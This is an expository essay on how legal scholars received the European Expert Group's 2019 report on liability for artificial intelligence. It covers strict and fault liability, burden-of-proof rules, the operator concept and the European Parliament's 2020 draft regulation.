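# How scholars received the European Expert Group's 2019 report on liability for artificial intelligence

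## What the report proposed and who wrote it

*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*, published in November 2019, sets out 34 findings on who should pay when artificial intelligence, connected devices or similar technology causes harm. Sixteen experts from the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies wrote it at the invitation of the European Commission. The report deals with tort law, which determines when a person who causes harm must compensate the victim even though they have no contract. Most tort rules in the European Union are national and differ considerably between member states. The main exception is producers' liability for defective products, which EU law has harmonised since 1985. The experts wanted changes to both national and EU law. Tort scholars have argued about their proposals ever since, above all about when a victim should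 be able to claim without proving that anyone did wrong, and which of the several parties behind a machine should pay.

### One accident, several kinds of liability

In one of the experts' examples, a retailer's small delivery robot injures a pedestrian on the street, and nobody can establish why. The robot may have left the factory with a defect. The retailer may have neglected an update that would have prevented the accident, or an employee may have overloaded the robot. A hacker may have tampered with it, teenagers may have jumped on it for fun, or a tile may have fallen from a nearby roof.

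Under fault liability, the pedestrian can recover from the retailer only if the retailer, or someone it is legally responsible for, meant to cause harm or failed to take due care. Neglecting the update might well count as a failure to take due care. But the pedestrian has to show what care the law required, that the retailer fell short of it, and that this caused the injury.

Product liability applies to a different defendant, the robot's producer, regardless of how careful the producer was. The robot must have been defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. Under the Product Liability Directive of 1985 (the 1985 Directive), the defect must also have existed when the producer put the robot into circulation.

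Strict liability requires neither fault nor defect. If the law imposed it on operators of delivery robots, the pedestrian would have to show little more than that the robot's operation had injured her. Many European countries already apply strict liability to trains, aircraft or motor vehicles, whose operation is lawful but puts other people at risk. Usage varies, and the experts also call the producer's liability "strict", since care is no defence to it. In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Christiane Wendehorst (2022), one of the sixteen experts, would reserve the word for liability that rests more or less on causation alone. Her usage is clearer, because proving a defect in a learning machine can be as hard as proving fault.

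The burden of proof determines which party loses if a fact stays in doubt. It normally lies on the victim. Courts in most civil law countries traditionally require near certainty, while common law courts require only a probability above 50%. With six possible causes and no evidence to separate them, the pedestrian could fail to meet even the lower standard against any defendant, and so recover nothing. A legislature can prevent this by reversing the burden, so that the defendant has to disprove the fact.

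### The experts and their mandate

The European Commission (2018) advertised for members of the liability group in March 2018, alongside a call for a separate group of experts on artificial intelligence. It split the liability group into two formations. According to CLEPA's *The European Commission has launched a call for experts for a group*, a notice from the association of European automotive suppliers, the Commission's department for industry was to run the product liability formation, which dealt with the 1985 Directive, and share the New Technologies Formation with the departments for digital technology and for justice. As Wendehorst recalls, stakeholders dominated the product liability formation, whereas the New Technologies Formation consisted mainly of academics and was the only one to publish an official report.

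Five of the sixteen came from Austria or Germany: Georg Borges, Ernst Karner, Bernhard Koch, Gerald Spindler and Wendehorst. Maria Lillà Montagnani and Ugo Pagallo came from Italy, and Marlena Jankowska-Augustyn and Piotr Machnikowski came from Poland. The others were Ryan Abbott (United Kingdom and United States), Eugenia Dacoronia (Greece), Nathalie Devillier (France), Alžběta Krausova (Czech Republic), Marie Motzfeldt (Denmark), Finbarr Murphy (Ireland) and Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell (Spain). The law firm Cooley and the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid attended as observers from the other formation.

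The Commission asked the group whether existing liability rules suited the new technologies and would encourage both investment and users' trust. The group could recommend changes to any national or EU rules on non-contractual liability, but not to safety standards. It met ten times between June 2018 and May 2019 and worked through cases on self-driving cars, smart homes, blockchain, healthcare applications, algorithmic decisions in finance and elsewhere, and drones. The report gives the group's own views, though its listing in the EU Publications Office's catalogue makes it look official. The Commission had set up the group as an independent body, and the Commission disclaimed responsibility for any use of the text.

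### The diagnosis

The experts concluded that national law already gives at least basic protection to people harmed by new technology, and that liability law has survived disruptive inventions before. But they worried that some victims would receive nothing, or less than if a person or a conventional machine had done the same damage.

The experts traced the difficulty to seven features of digital technology: complexity, opacity, openness to later change, autonomy, limited predictability, dependence on outside data, and vulnerability to attack. If a smoke detector stays silent during a fire because of bad wiring, for example, someone can see the fault. If the firmware is at fault, an expert has to analyse the code, and if the software developed through machine learning, the expert may be able to test what it does but not explain it. The victim must pay for this analysis before knowing whether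 the claim has any prospect of success. Updates add to the difficulty because a flaw may have been there from the beginning or may have arrived with a later version, perhaps from another firm, and the victim does not know whom to sue until she knows which.

Fault liability is hard to apply to systems that go on learning without direct human control, because it presupposes some standard of proper conduct and no well-established standard existed for them. If a developer used the best knowledge available and the system later made a harmful choice of its own, there may be no careless act. The 1985 Directive has a different weakness, because its drafters had in mind a material object that the producer sells once and then no longer controls. Lawyers in 2019 could not agree whether software was a "product". Most member states also allowed the development risk defence, under which a producer escapes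 liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect.

The experts thought no single remedy could cover the range of machines and risks (finding 4), so they proposed several that can apply side by side.

### The findings

Findings 9 to 12 deal with strict liability. The experts would impose it where a technology typically threatens significant harm, comparable to the dangers that strict liability already covers, but not merely because the technology is new. For the time being, they mainly had in mind things that move through public places, such as vehicles, drones, and delivery or cleaning robots of a certain weight and speed. The retailer's robot is a plausible candidate, while smart home appliances typically are not. Stationary surgical or industrial robots may not be either, since they endanger few people, who usually have a contractual claim or workers'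 compensation. The first of the two main disputes is about how far this line can be defended.

The second concerns the person who pays. The experts called this person the operator, meaning whoever controls the risk of the technology's operation and benefits from it. They preferred the word to "owner", "user" or "keeper" because much of the control over an autonomous machine may lie with someone else. The owner of a self-driving car decides when and where it goes, and is its frontend operator. The firm that continuously supplies its map data, software and navigation is the backend operator. If a technology has both, strict liability should fall on the one with more control over the risk. The experts conceded that this could leave people uncertain about who is liable, and thought legislators should ideally decide that beforehand, for example by fixing liability on the provider who enters a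 highly automated car in the national register. They also wanted to reconsider old defences, such as the unavoidable event, which make little sense without a human driver.

Findings 13 to 15 concern producers. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies wanted product liability to cover digital products and components as well as tangible ones, and to include defects that arise after sale, as long as the producer still controls the updates. In the group's view, a missing update could itself be a defect. The group also wanted to abolish the development risk defence, although the commentary beneath the finding is milder, and would deny producers the defence where it was predictable that unforeseen developments might occur. If the victim can prove that the technology harmed her, but could prove the defect only with disproportionate difficulty or cost, the group thought the producer should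 have to prove that there was no defect.

Fault liability also remains, with more specific duties. Operators must choose the right system for the task, monitor it and maintain it (finding 16). Producers must design, describe and market their products so that operators can fulfil these duties, and must monitor the products after sale (finding 17). A retailer that keeps its drones flying through a forecast storm could therefore be strictly liable for the risk inherent in drones and also liable for its carelessness in not grounding them.

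Findings 18 and 19 rest on an analogy with employment. In many situations the law holds a principal liable for the wrongs of a human helper, which lawyers call vicarious liability. The experts saw no reason why a hospital should escape liability by using a surgical robot instead of a surgeon. They discussed at some length what counts as misconduct in a robot, without reaching a final conclusion. They found it most convincing to measure the robot against a human until robots prevent harm better than humans do, and from then on against comparable technology on the market. Under the human standard, a cut twice as long as a surgeon would have made is clearly misconduct. However, the operator's liability would only match what national law already provides for human helpers. German law, for example, exempts a principal who chose and supervised the helper with due care.

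The longest group, findings 20 to 27, is about evidence. The experts recommend that producers build in the means to record what a machine does, where the record would typically be essential and the cost and intrusion are proportionate. They would require this of a self-driving car but not of a talking doll, because the doll would have to record a child's conversations. If the log is missing or the defendant withholds it, the court should presume that it would have proved the victim's point, though the defendant may rebut this. Breach of a statutory safety rule, including one on cybersecurity, should shift the burden of proving causation, fault or defect, provided that the rule was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The experts also considered a presumption in favour of firms that comply, but rejected it because threats change faster than rules do.

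In other cases, the victim should still prove what caused her harm. A court may make this easier after weighing six factors, including how likely it is that the technology contributed and how well its inner workings can be reconstructed after the event. This could decide the pedestrian's case. If the possible causes within the retailer's sphere are together significantly more likely than all the others, the retailer should have to prove that none of them caused the harm. The burden of proving fault should shift once the victim has proved that the technology caused the harm, if establishing the standard of care and its breach would be disproportionately difficult and costly (finding 27).

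Several of the remaining findings (28 to 32) are technical. The most inventive concerns firms that jointly supply a "commercial and technological unit", such as a smart alarm system and the platform it runs on. If the victim can show that part of the unit failed, but not which part, each firm should be liable for the whole loss, so that nobody profits from splitting one product among several companies.

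The experts were cautious about compulsory insurance. They considered it suitable for frequent or severe harm that operators could not afford to compensate themselves (finding 33), but warned that insurers may be unwilling to cover unfamiliar risks, in which case requiring insurance would keep the technology off the market. They gave compensation funds a supporting role, mainly for victims of uninsured or unidentified machines (finding 34).

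Finally, the experts saw no need to make machines legal persons (finding 8), an idea the European Parliament had raised in 2017 as an "electronic personality" for robots. They argued that a car liable in its own name could pay damages only if someone gave it assets or insurance. Victims would pursue the people behind the car anyway if it had too little, and its personality would be a mere formality if it had enough. Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, wrongly lists electronic personhood among the experts' proposals.

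### Parliament's draft of October 2020

Eleven months after the report came out, the European Parliament adopted the resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), which asked the Commission to propose a regulation and included a full draft. The draft never became law. It would make operators of high-risk systems strictly liable, with force majeure as their only general defence, compulsory insurance, and a ceiling of €2 million for death or injury. An annex was to list these systems exhaustively, but Parliament left it blank. Operators of all other systems would be liable only for fault. The draft takes its distinction between frontend and backend operators from the report, and Wendehorst writes that she devised it herself. Critics have often attacked the experts' ideas by way of this draft, so the differences between the two matter. The experts would place strict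 liability on the one operator with more control. Parliament would make all operators jointly liable, so that a victim could claim the whole sum from any of them, and they would then divide it according to their degrees of control. A backend operator whom the 1985 Directive already covers as a producer would remain under that Directive. The two also differ on who must prove fault. The experts would reverse the burden of proof if proof is disproportionately hard or costly, if the log is missing or the defendant withholds it, or if the defendant broke a safety rule meant to prevent such harm. Parliament would have courts presume fault in every case outside the high-risk list, which Wendehorst points out would include a claim against a consumer with a smart lawnmower.

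## When liability should require no fault

### The test and its premise

In Finding 9, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies calls strict liability appropriate "if, for example," a technology operates in non-private environments and may typically cause significant harm. A footnote defines significance as the interplay of the harm's potential frequency and severity, so a rare catastrophe or a frequent, moderately severe injury could qualify. The group gives no figure for either factor and relies instead on examples. Delivery robots would qualify for strict liability, while smart home appliances typically would not.

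The test rests on finding 5, that comparable risks call for similar rules. If a pedestrian hit by a conventional car can already get compensation without proving fault, she should not fare worse because software was steering, or because the vehicle was a heavy delivery robot that the traffic statutes do not mention. But the member states disagree about which dangers deserve strict liability, so what counts as comparable to a risk already covered differs from country to country. Italy, Estonia, Hungary and several others have a general clause for dangerous activities, which their courts interpret quite differently. In France, merely keeping a thing can make a person strictly liable for the harm it does. Other countries have only a handful of statutes on particular risks, and only Austria lets its courts extend such statutes by analogy.

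### Objections to the threshold

Bertolini and Episcopo (2021), in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, objected first to the experts' subject, "AI and other emerging technologies". The category includes robots, online platforms, smart homes and trading software, which in their view share no feature on which a liability rule could be based. They rejected autonomy as that feature because a robotic prosthesis is designed to have none, since it should obey its wearer, and an autonomous vacuum cleaner raises quite different concerns from software that advises doctors. The experts had themselves said that no single solution could fit so many risks, but Bertolini and Episcopo think that sorting everything into high and low risk in effect imposes one. This criticism is only partly fair, because the sorting decides only whether the operator should be strictly liable,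 and the experts thought most member states could largely settle that by extending existing statutes.

The charge of circularity is more serious. Harm counts as significant if it is frequent or severe enough, and nobody has said how much is enough. A legislature could solve this by listing the high-risk applications, but then the list would determine who is strictly liable and the definition would be superfluous. Without a list, operators would learn which standard applied to them only when a judge told them, after the harm. "Circular" is perhaps too strong, since existing strict liability offers at least a rough benchmark. But the uncertainty is real, and it conflicts with the experts' own argument that unpredictable liability discourages innovation more than a clear statutory rule does, because a clear rule defines the risk and helps to make it insurable.

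Bertolini and Episcopo also doubt that anyone could measure the risks. Data on the safety of new technology are often scarce, and the technology changes after sale. Specialist firms modify industrial robots to suit each customer, for instance, so figures from one factory may be a poor guide to the risks in another. This is a good reason not to rely entirely on numerical estimates of risk, but not to prefer Bertolini and Episcopo's own approach. That approach would require much the same data, because legislators would have to consider the size of potential losses and the state of the insurance market for each type of machine.

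They also see no reason to limit strict liability to severe harm. A person with a small loss is the least likely to pay for a lawsuit in which she must prove fault. If thousands of such people do not sue, the firm passes a large cost on to them and gains an unfair advantage over safer competitors.

Last, they object that where a technology operates and whether it moves are poor guides to how dangerous it is. Of the three considerations behind the experts' examples, they accept one, whether the victim already has another route to compensation, and reject the other two. They test this objection with their own cases.

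Bertolini and Episcopo are right that technology used in a private home can also cause serious harm. A smart appliance can set fire to a house and kill everyone inside, including guests who never accepted the risk. The experts could agree, since they wrote "for example" and never made a public place a necessary condition. But this danger alone does not justify strict liability for the appliance, because an ordinary cooker can burn a house down as well. Where national law does not hold the cooker's owner strictly liable, the principle of equal treatment gives no reason to single out the smart appliance.

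Diagnostic software makes the experts' emphasis on heavy moving objects harder to justify, because a wrong diagnosis can kill. They could reply that the patient usually has a contract with the hospital, and that under finding 18 a hospital would be liable for software that replaces a doctor much as it is liable for the doctor. That reply is weaker if the software only advises a doctor who then decides, because the patient may again have to prove that the doctor was careless. The emphasis therefore leaves out a severe physical risk without a good reason.

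Bertolini and Episcopo ask whether a mobile robot inside a factory would count as high-risk simply because it moves. If so, the law would favour fixed robots over mobile ones, regardless of which were more useful. The experts discussed a similar case, in which a robot carrying heavy components leaves its path because of a sensor fault, exits the factory and runs into a passer-by. They thought the passer-by should recover damages without proving fault, but factory staff normally have workers' compensation. The sensible reading is that strict liability should depend on who is exposed and what other protection they have, and that movement matters only because it can bring a machine into contact with strangers. That is a better rule than the one in finding 9, but it may give two victims of the same robot different rights.

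Bertolini and Episcopo want separate rules for each class of application instead of a general threshold, as legislators have already made for drones and driverless cars. They generally prefer strict liability, provided that the law clearly names one responsible party, but they would decide class by class whether it is needed, whether to cap damages and whether insurers could cover the risk. This approach would cause delays, because legislators would have to pass a new statute for any new machine that fits no existing class. The experts wanted similar rules for similar dangers so that victims would be treated equally, but Bertolini and Episcopo see no value in uniformity for its own sake.

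Bertolini has since moved closer to a general category. According to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*, Bertolini's 2025 study calls for a dedicated strict liability regime for systems defined as high-risk under the AI Act, the EU's AI safety law. Using a category already defined in law partly answers the complaint that operators cannot know their position in advance. But legislators created that category to decide which systems need safety rules, and a system can need safety rules without being a good candidate for strict liability.

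### Why strict liability might cover only physical risks

Wendehorst had argued in 2020 that safety law should take account of discrimination, manipulation and similar social harms, but that strict liability should cover only physical risks: death, injury and property damage, along with damage to data and psychological harm that amounts to a recognised illness. A court can establish such harm objectively, and the law does not readily let a technology cause it without compensation. Financial loss that does not result from physical harm is different, because people cause one another such losses all the time without doing anything wrong.

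Wendehorst gives the example of recruitment software that advises an employer against a candidate. Even if the advice is sound and involves no discrimination, the candidate loses a salary, and someone would have to pay for that loss if causing it were enough for liability. She thought Parliament's draft could lead to this result if its high-risk list included recruitment software. For such harm, she would require a further wrong, such as a breach of anti-discrimination law.

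Not every physical risk should justify strict liability either. If a smart watering system floods a house, the risk is typical of the product. If a burglar hacks the system to switch off the alarm, the risk is typical of connected devices in general, and Wendehorst would include it because victims seldom find the hacker. If someone cuts a finger on a sharp edge of the handle, the injury has nothing to do with the system's special features, and strict liability should not apply. Strict liability is useful to the flood victim, who may never find out whether the cause was the watering system, a separately bought humidity sensor or a faulty weather feed, but can easily see that the water came from the pipes.

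Even within these limits, Wendehorst would keep strict liability narrow, because a person who has taken every sensible precaution may still have to pay. She would keep fault liability for all kinds of risk, since a careful person is not at fault. Her list of likely candidates for strict liability is close to the experts' own list of heavy objects moving in public, with big lawnmowers added. Her reasons for excluding hiring software are convincing, but they do not justify excluding diagnostic software, which poses a physical risk under her own classification, even if a doctor decides how to act on its results. She would extend strict liability to some risks of that kind, with a defence where the doctor's reliance on the software was entirely unreasonable, but her list does not include diagnostic software.

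### What strict liability adds to due care

There is also an economic case for having both fault and strict liability. Li, Faure and Havu (2022), in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, distinguish between how carefully people act and how much they do. A court can check whether a retailer maintained its robot, but it can rarely judge whether the retailer should have sent the robot out at all, because that depends on what the trip was worth. If courts set the standard of care correctly, so that any further precaution would cost more than the harm it prevents, both rules give the retailer a reason to meet it. Harm that still occurs when everyone has been careful falls on the victim under fault liability and on the retailer under strict liability.

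Suppose a robot trip is worth €15 to its operator. Without care, the expected harm to pedestrians is €30 a trip. Care costs €4 a trip and reduces the expected harm to €13. Assume for now that every victim with a valid claim recovers in full.

| Operator's choice | Gain to society | Operator's gain under fault liability | Operator's gain under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip without care | 15 − 30 = −15 | 15 − 30 = −15 | 15 − 30 = −15 |
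| Trip with care | 15 − 4 − 13 = −2 | 15 − 4 = 11 | 15 − 4 − 13 = −2 |
| No trip | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under fault liability, the operator does everything the law requires by taking care. It runs the trip and gains €11, while the pedestrians bear the €13 loss, so society loses €2. Under strict liability, the operator would bear the €13 loss and so would not run the trip.

Suppose instead that care reduced the expected harm to €1. The trip would benefit society by €10 and would go ahead under either rule. Strict liability would now stop only trips worth between €4 and €5 to the operator, rather than those worth between €4 and €17. This is the argument for making fault liability the normal rule. The legal scholar Gerhard Wagner, whom Li and colleagues cite on this point, defended fault liability in 2021 for ordinary risks that due care nearly removes. Li and colleagues likewise recommend it as the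 starting point for frontend operators, except where the activity could cause severe harm and the operator has substantial control over the system. They treat developers and backend operators more strictly.

They also warn that strict liability for lesser risks would discourage useful activities. In the example, strict liability stops only trips that do more harm than good, but it could stop useful trips if other people benefit in ways the operator cannot charge for. If each trip also spared the neighbourhood €5 of harm from van traffic, society would gain €3 from it, but a strictly liable operator would still cancel it. Strict liability also gives pedestrians less reason to keep out of the robots' way, and no liability rule leads both operators and pedestrians to choose the right amount of activity.

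Li and colleagues analyse incentives and deliberately leave aside how losses ought to be distributed. Someone who thinks it unfair for pedestrians to bear the losses caused by a retailer's deliveries will want strict liability even where it changes nobody's behaviour.

### Whether easier proof can rescue fault liability

In the example, fault liability deters carelessness only because careless operators pay damages. If just one victim in ten could prove her case, a careless operator would expect to pay €3 a trip in damages, less than the €4 that care costs, and would save money by being careless. This is why the complaint about small claims matters. Strict liability would not solve the problem by itself, because the operator would still save money by being careless if only one victim in ten recovered damages. It helps to the extent that the victim has less to prove.

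The experts' rules on evidence are meant to address the same difficulty while keeping liability based on fault. But however easy it becomes to prove fault, an operator who was careful can still show that it took care, keep the €11 and go on running trips that cost society €2. Easier proof can therefore replace strict liability where care removes most of the risk, but not where a large risk remains.

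Even within that limit, proving fault is complicated. The experts divided a machine user's conduct into four decisions: whether to act at all, whether to use a machine for the purpose, which machine to choose, and how to operate and monitor it. Any of these decisions may be careless, and the victim has usually not seen the user make them.

Logs are meant to help with this. In one of the experts' illustrations, two self-driving cars collide, though they would normally negotiate by radio which goes first. The owner of one refuses to disclose its data. The court should then presume that her car signalled to the other to go ahead but went first anyway. If her car had never recorded the exchange, she would face the same presumption but could recover what she paid from the producer.

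Bertolini and Episcopo point out that a firm could avoid the presumption simply by handing over the data. The victim must then find the relevant part and pay an engineer to interpret it, and nobody with a claim for €2,000 will spend €3,000 on that. The experts had partly foreseen the problem. They wanted the data in readable form and treated its comprehensibility as a factor in deciding who should prove causation. An engineer's fee larger than the claim also looks like the kind of disproportionate cost for which they would reverse the burden of proving fault or a defect. But the victim has to sue before she knows whether the judge will agree. The judge may also reverse the burden on only some points, for instance by requiring the producer to disprove the defect while she still has to prove that the defect caused her injury.

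Shifting the burden of proof after a breach of safety rules raises a similar difficulty. Bertolini and Episcopo object that proving the breach can take as much technical work as certifying the product, which small manufacturers already struggle to afford. They also argue that a proven breach should establish liability outright, which goes too far. In another of the experts' illustrations, someone hacks a home network, and the victim shows that her smart kettle did not meet the cybersecurity rules. The experts would let the kettle's producer avoid liability by proving that the hacker got in through a different device, while automatic liability would make the producer pay anyway.

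Bertolini and Episcopo suggest presuming defect and causation, especially for socially desirable products, and letting the producer or operator rebut both. This would spare victims the engineer's fee. It also goes further than ordinary strict liability, which still requires the victim to show that the machine harmed her. Wendehorst's warning applies here: the less a victim has to prove about causation, the more often a firm will pay for harm that had another cause. Such a broad presumption would need limits, and Bertolini and Episcopo criticise the experts for drawing limits of this sort badly.

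The remaining objection is that national courts would apply the experts' proposals differently. Courts already have several ways of helping a victim who cannot prove causation. Some accept prima facie evidence, which relies on experience to infer what probably happened. The defendant can rebut it by showing a genuine possibility that events took another course. If a court reverses the burden of proof, showing that possibility is not enough. A claim over the same robot accident could therefore succeed under one approach and fail under the other. Bertolini and Episcopo expect member states to differ both on when to help the victim and on what the defendant must show, which would reproduce the fragmentation that reform should reduce. They see no reason why the EU could not legislate on rules of evidence so closely tied to liability.

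The experts said they held back on causation because prescribing any particular measure risked interfering with national rules of procedure. They offered their list of factors as guidance, to help national laws develop along similar lines. Their caution is understandable, since even under the 1985 Directive the EU's Court of Justice had in 2017 let French courts keep a far-reaching presumption that a vaccine had caused a patient's illness, as long as it did not reverse the burden of proof. On fault, however, the experts recommended a clear rule reversing the burden. They knew that courts could often reach similar results through their own procedures, but thought a clear rule would make the law more uniform and predictable. That argument applies equally to causation, which the pedestrian hit by a delivery robot has to prove before the question of fault arises.

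## Who counts as the operator

### Control and benefit

National laws that impose strict liability for cars and aircraft usually place it on the owner or keeper. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies debated at length whether this should change once vehicles drive themselves. Human error used to cause the vast majority of road accidents, but in future most will result from technical malfunctions, which the producer can usually prevent more cheaply than the owner. Yet the owner still decides when, where and why the car is used, and benefits from the trip. The experts added that strictly liable producers would pass their insurance costs on to owners through higher prices anyway. But if owners end up paying under either rule, that is no reason to prefer one of them.

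The debate led the experts to replace "owner", "user" and "keeper" with "operator", meaning someone who both controls the machine and benefits from it. Control is a matter of degree. Switching the machine on gives a person a little control, and entering a destination or setting a robot's next task gives more. A firm that keeps rewriting the algorithms may have still more, so liability can move from the owner to the firm as machines become more autonomous. Wendehorst, who devised the distinction between frontend and backend operators, says a frontend operator can be an owner or anyone else who deploys the device long term, decides how to use it and bears the economic risk of using it.

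The second condition, benefit, excludes few commercial suppliers. In the experts' view, a backend operator benefits if it profits from the data that the machine generates, charges by the duration or intensity of use, or charges a one-off price based on expected use. Zech (2021), in *Liability for AI*, asked whether it makes sense to excuse a person who fully controls a risk but gains nothing from it, though he thought such a case almost unthinkable. Benefit is more useful for excluding people with very little control. An employee who switches on the retailer's delivery robot controls it in the experts' minimal sense, but the retailer gets the benefit. When two parties both qualify as operators, the experts compare only their control, because benefit is hard to quantify.

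### Two tests of the definition

In the experts' example of a privately owned self-driving car, the backend operator is the producer or another service provider, which decides when the car needs maintenance. A company that runs a fleet of such cars as a transport service and provides their technical support is both the frontend and the backend operator. Its passengers benefit from the ride and may enter the destination, but the experts evidently do not regard them as operators.

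The car in the example is simpler than many real ones, because a single firm provides all its technical support. In another case, the manufacturer might update the driving software while an independent company supplies the maps. If an outdated map shows a closed lane as open, the car could drive into roadworks and injure a worker. It is unclear whether the map company would count as an operator. The expert group defines a backend operator as someone who continuously defines the technology's features and also provides essential support. The map company provides support, but it is debatable whether it defines any of the car's features. Li and colleagues also mention cloud services, road managers and satellite navigation, and find it difficult to tell whether such a service is part of the same system as the car or a separate process.

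If the map company counts, the worker faces three possible operators, and who is liable depends largely on which risk an operator is supposed to control. If it is the particular risk that led to the accident, the map company may be the right defendant. But the worker would first have to discover that the map was wrong, and strict liability should spare her that kind of inquiry. The experts wrote of control over "the risks of the operation", which more naturally means the operation as a whole. On that reading, the manufacturer would probably pay, since its software determines how much the car relies on the map, and it could then try to recover the money from the map company. The experts also thought that where several firms act as backend operators, someone would have to designate one of them for each car.

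The legal scholar Gerhard Wagner raises a different case, in which a manufacturer rents out its cars through a subsidiary. If the subsidiary owns the cars, decides where to station them and collects the fares, it is the frontend operator. The parent updates the software, so it is the backend operator and probably has more control. Holding the parent liable is sensible, because a manufacturer could otherwise place its cars in a subsidiary with few assets and leave victims to sue that subsidiary. However, the experts also suggested making the provider that runs the system and enters the car in the national register liable. If the subsidiary did both, the parent would escape strict liability as an operator, and victims would depend on the subsidiary's insurance unless they could prove a defect.

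### Comparing degrees of control

Even with only two candidates, it may be impossible to say who has more control. A car's expected harm is the distance it travels multiplied by the risk per kilometre. If a car covers 10,000 kilometres a year at an expected harm of 2 cents per kilometre, the total is €200 a year. The owner can halve this by driving half as far, and the manufacturer can halve it by making the software twice as safe. Neither has more control in any arithmetical sense, so the comparison needs a further criterion, such as who can reduce the harm at lower cost. The experts hinted at one when they said that the backend operator should pay if it is the party best placed to control, reduce and insure the risks. They expected the frontend operator to have more control "very often", but did not specify when the backend operator would have more.

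When an owner and a manufacturer do not know which of them is liable, they must either both insure against the same accident or risk being uninsured. A victim may sue one of them and learn only from the judgment that the other had more control.

The experts hoped that legislators would name the liable operator in advance, based on who has more control, so that courts would seldom have to compare the operators' control themselves. This works well for cars, which are registered, but less well for cleaning robots, which may not be. Until a legislature acts, courts would still have to make the comparison.

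Wendehorst comes closer to a usable rule. In doubtful cases, particularly where no official register exists, she would treat the producer or the representative responsible for the product's safety as the backend operator. This rule picks out one backend operator among several, but it does not settle whether the backend or the frontend operator should be liable. Her answer to that question depends on whether the kind of machine is familiar or new. Most member states already make the keeper of a car strictly liable, and it hardly matters to the victim whether the brakes or the algorithm failed. She would therefore keep one regime for all cars, though legislators could move liability to the backend operator above a certain level of automation. For machines with no equivalent before AI, she would make the backend operator or producer liable, since it controls most of what is new about the risk.

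Wendehorst would never impose this new liability on consumers. Parliament's draft provided for a review of the list of high-risk systems at least every six months, and private owners can hardly be expected to follow the changes and adjust their insurance each time. Her rules are far more predictable than deciding after every accident who had more control. But for new machines, the liable party under her rules is usually the producer, so it is unclear why the law needs the word "operator" for these machines.

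### One entry point for victims

Bertolini and Episcopo object that the operator concept increases the number of possible defendants, because it adds the operator's liability to the producer's existing liability for defects. After a car crash, a victim might have claims against the producer, a backend operator such as the manager of a smart road, and the car's owner and driver, who might both be frontend operators. Working out each party's share makes litigation more expensive, and some victims with small claims will give up. They think reform should mainly aim to give victims a single entry point, meaning one party to sue, who can insure the risk and spread the cost among users through the price.

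The objection is stronger against Parliament's draft, which made all operators jointly liable, than against the experts, who wanted strict liability to fall on only one. A victim who knows which operator that is can claim from it alone. The experts also did explain, at least in part, how operator and producer liability relate. They wanted the two to coexist, and gave the example of an operator who compensates the victim and then recovers some or all of the money from the producer of a defective car.

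Bertolini and Episcopo also worry that victims will sue the weaker party, for instance the owner, who will then lack the money or the incentive to recover the compensation from the producer. Suppose that an owner has paid a victim €8,000 and would need a €10,000 expert opinion to prove that the software was defective. The owner will not sue the producer, who will then have no financial reason to correct the software. But if one insurer has paid 500 such claims over the same defect, the opinion costs it only €20 a claim and is well worth buying. The problem is therefore less serious for cars, whose owners normally have liability insurance, than for robots whose owners do not.

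Bertolini and Episcopo considered extending to producers the experts' rule on firms that jointly supply a technological unit, so that the victim could claim the whole loss from any of them. This would encourage the firms to agree in advance on how to share losses. But the victim could still choose to claim from the owner, so they did not regard it as a full solution. They also doubted that the party with physical control over a machine is always the best one to manage the cost of accidents. That criticism applies more to a narrow idea of control, such as holding the remote, than to the experts' idea, which includes software updates and takes account of the power to insure.

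### The backend operator and the manufacturer

*Liability Rules for the Digital Age* (Wagner 2022) argues that the backend operator in Parliament's draft is more or less identical to the manufacturer, provided that the manufacturer keeps supplying data and digital services after the sale. Product liability already covers manufacturers, so a second regime for the same firms needs some justification. Wagner had already made the point in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence: A Proposal of the European Parliament* (2021), where he wrote that the concept of a backend operator causes needless friction with the 1985 Directive.

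Parliament's draft covered a backend operator only if the 1985 Directive did not already cover its liability. Zech points out that this condition can be read in two ways. If it means that the Directive applies to manufacturers in general, the draft leaves them out. If it means that the Directive covers the particular harm, a manufacturer could still be strictly liable where the Directive gives the victim nothing. Suppose a self-driving car injures a cyclist although its software had no defect. On the first reading, the cyclist can claim only from the owner, who had almost no influence on how the car drove. On the second, she can also claim from the manufacturer. *The European Parliament proposal for a regulation on liability*, a separate article by Zech, concluded that the draft did not fully clarify the manufacturers' responsibility.

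The experts avoided this gap by letting operator liability and product liability apply side by side. Wagner infers that they built liability around an operator because product liability lay outside their mandate. This is plausible, since the Commission had assigned the 1985 Directive to the expert group's other formation. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the experts did propose extensive changes to product liability. They also started with operators because most national regimes of strict liability already apply to owners and keepers and would need only a simple extension.

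The duplication is also less complete than Wagner suggests. Even if both regimes cover the same firm, the injured cyclist must prove a defect to succeed in product liability, whereas a strictly liable operator would have to pay her even if the car had no defect. In 2019 the operator concept could also cover firms that product liability might miss, such as a company that supplied only navigation services.

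Li and colleagues agree with Wagner that it has become hard to distinguish creating a system from operating it, but they reach a different conclusion. They think it would be strange to apply different rules to developers and backend operators, because the two complement each other's work, and would make both strictly liable as a starting point. Backend operators would be strictly liable regardless of how dangerous the application is, which goes well beyond the experts' threshold of significant harm.

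Wagner's point is more persuasive as an argument about where the rule belongs. If legislators want manufacturers to pay without proof of a defect, they can write that into product liability law and need no new category of defendant. Zech proposes this change for clearly defined high-risk systems. In his view, the defect requirement makes product liability a form of fault liability in practice, so manufacturers have too little reason to reduce the risks that remain after careful design.

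Wendehorst concedes much of this. She suggests that a small change to product liability might serve the same purpose, perhaps better and with less disruption. The victim would only have to show that the AI might have caused damage of that type. A person hit by a cleaning robot that moved towards her could claim, but not a person who tripped over it while it was switched off. She still thinks separate strict liability might be worth having, mainly for its symbolic value, because it could increase public trust and end national debates that might split the market.

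### Choosing the person who pays

Wagner would place any new liability on manufacturers, and welcomed the Commission's 2022 decision to focus on them. He compares the user of a self-driving car to a bus passenger, who should not have to pay for an accident. Strict liability cannot make the user drive more carefully, because the user does not drive, but the manufacturer can make the system safer and keep improving it. Li and colleagues think the comparison goes too far, since owners can still cause accidents by neglecting maintenance or updates. But such neglect is a matter for fault liability, which Wagner would keep.

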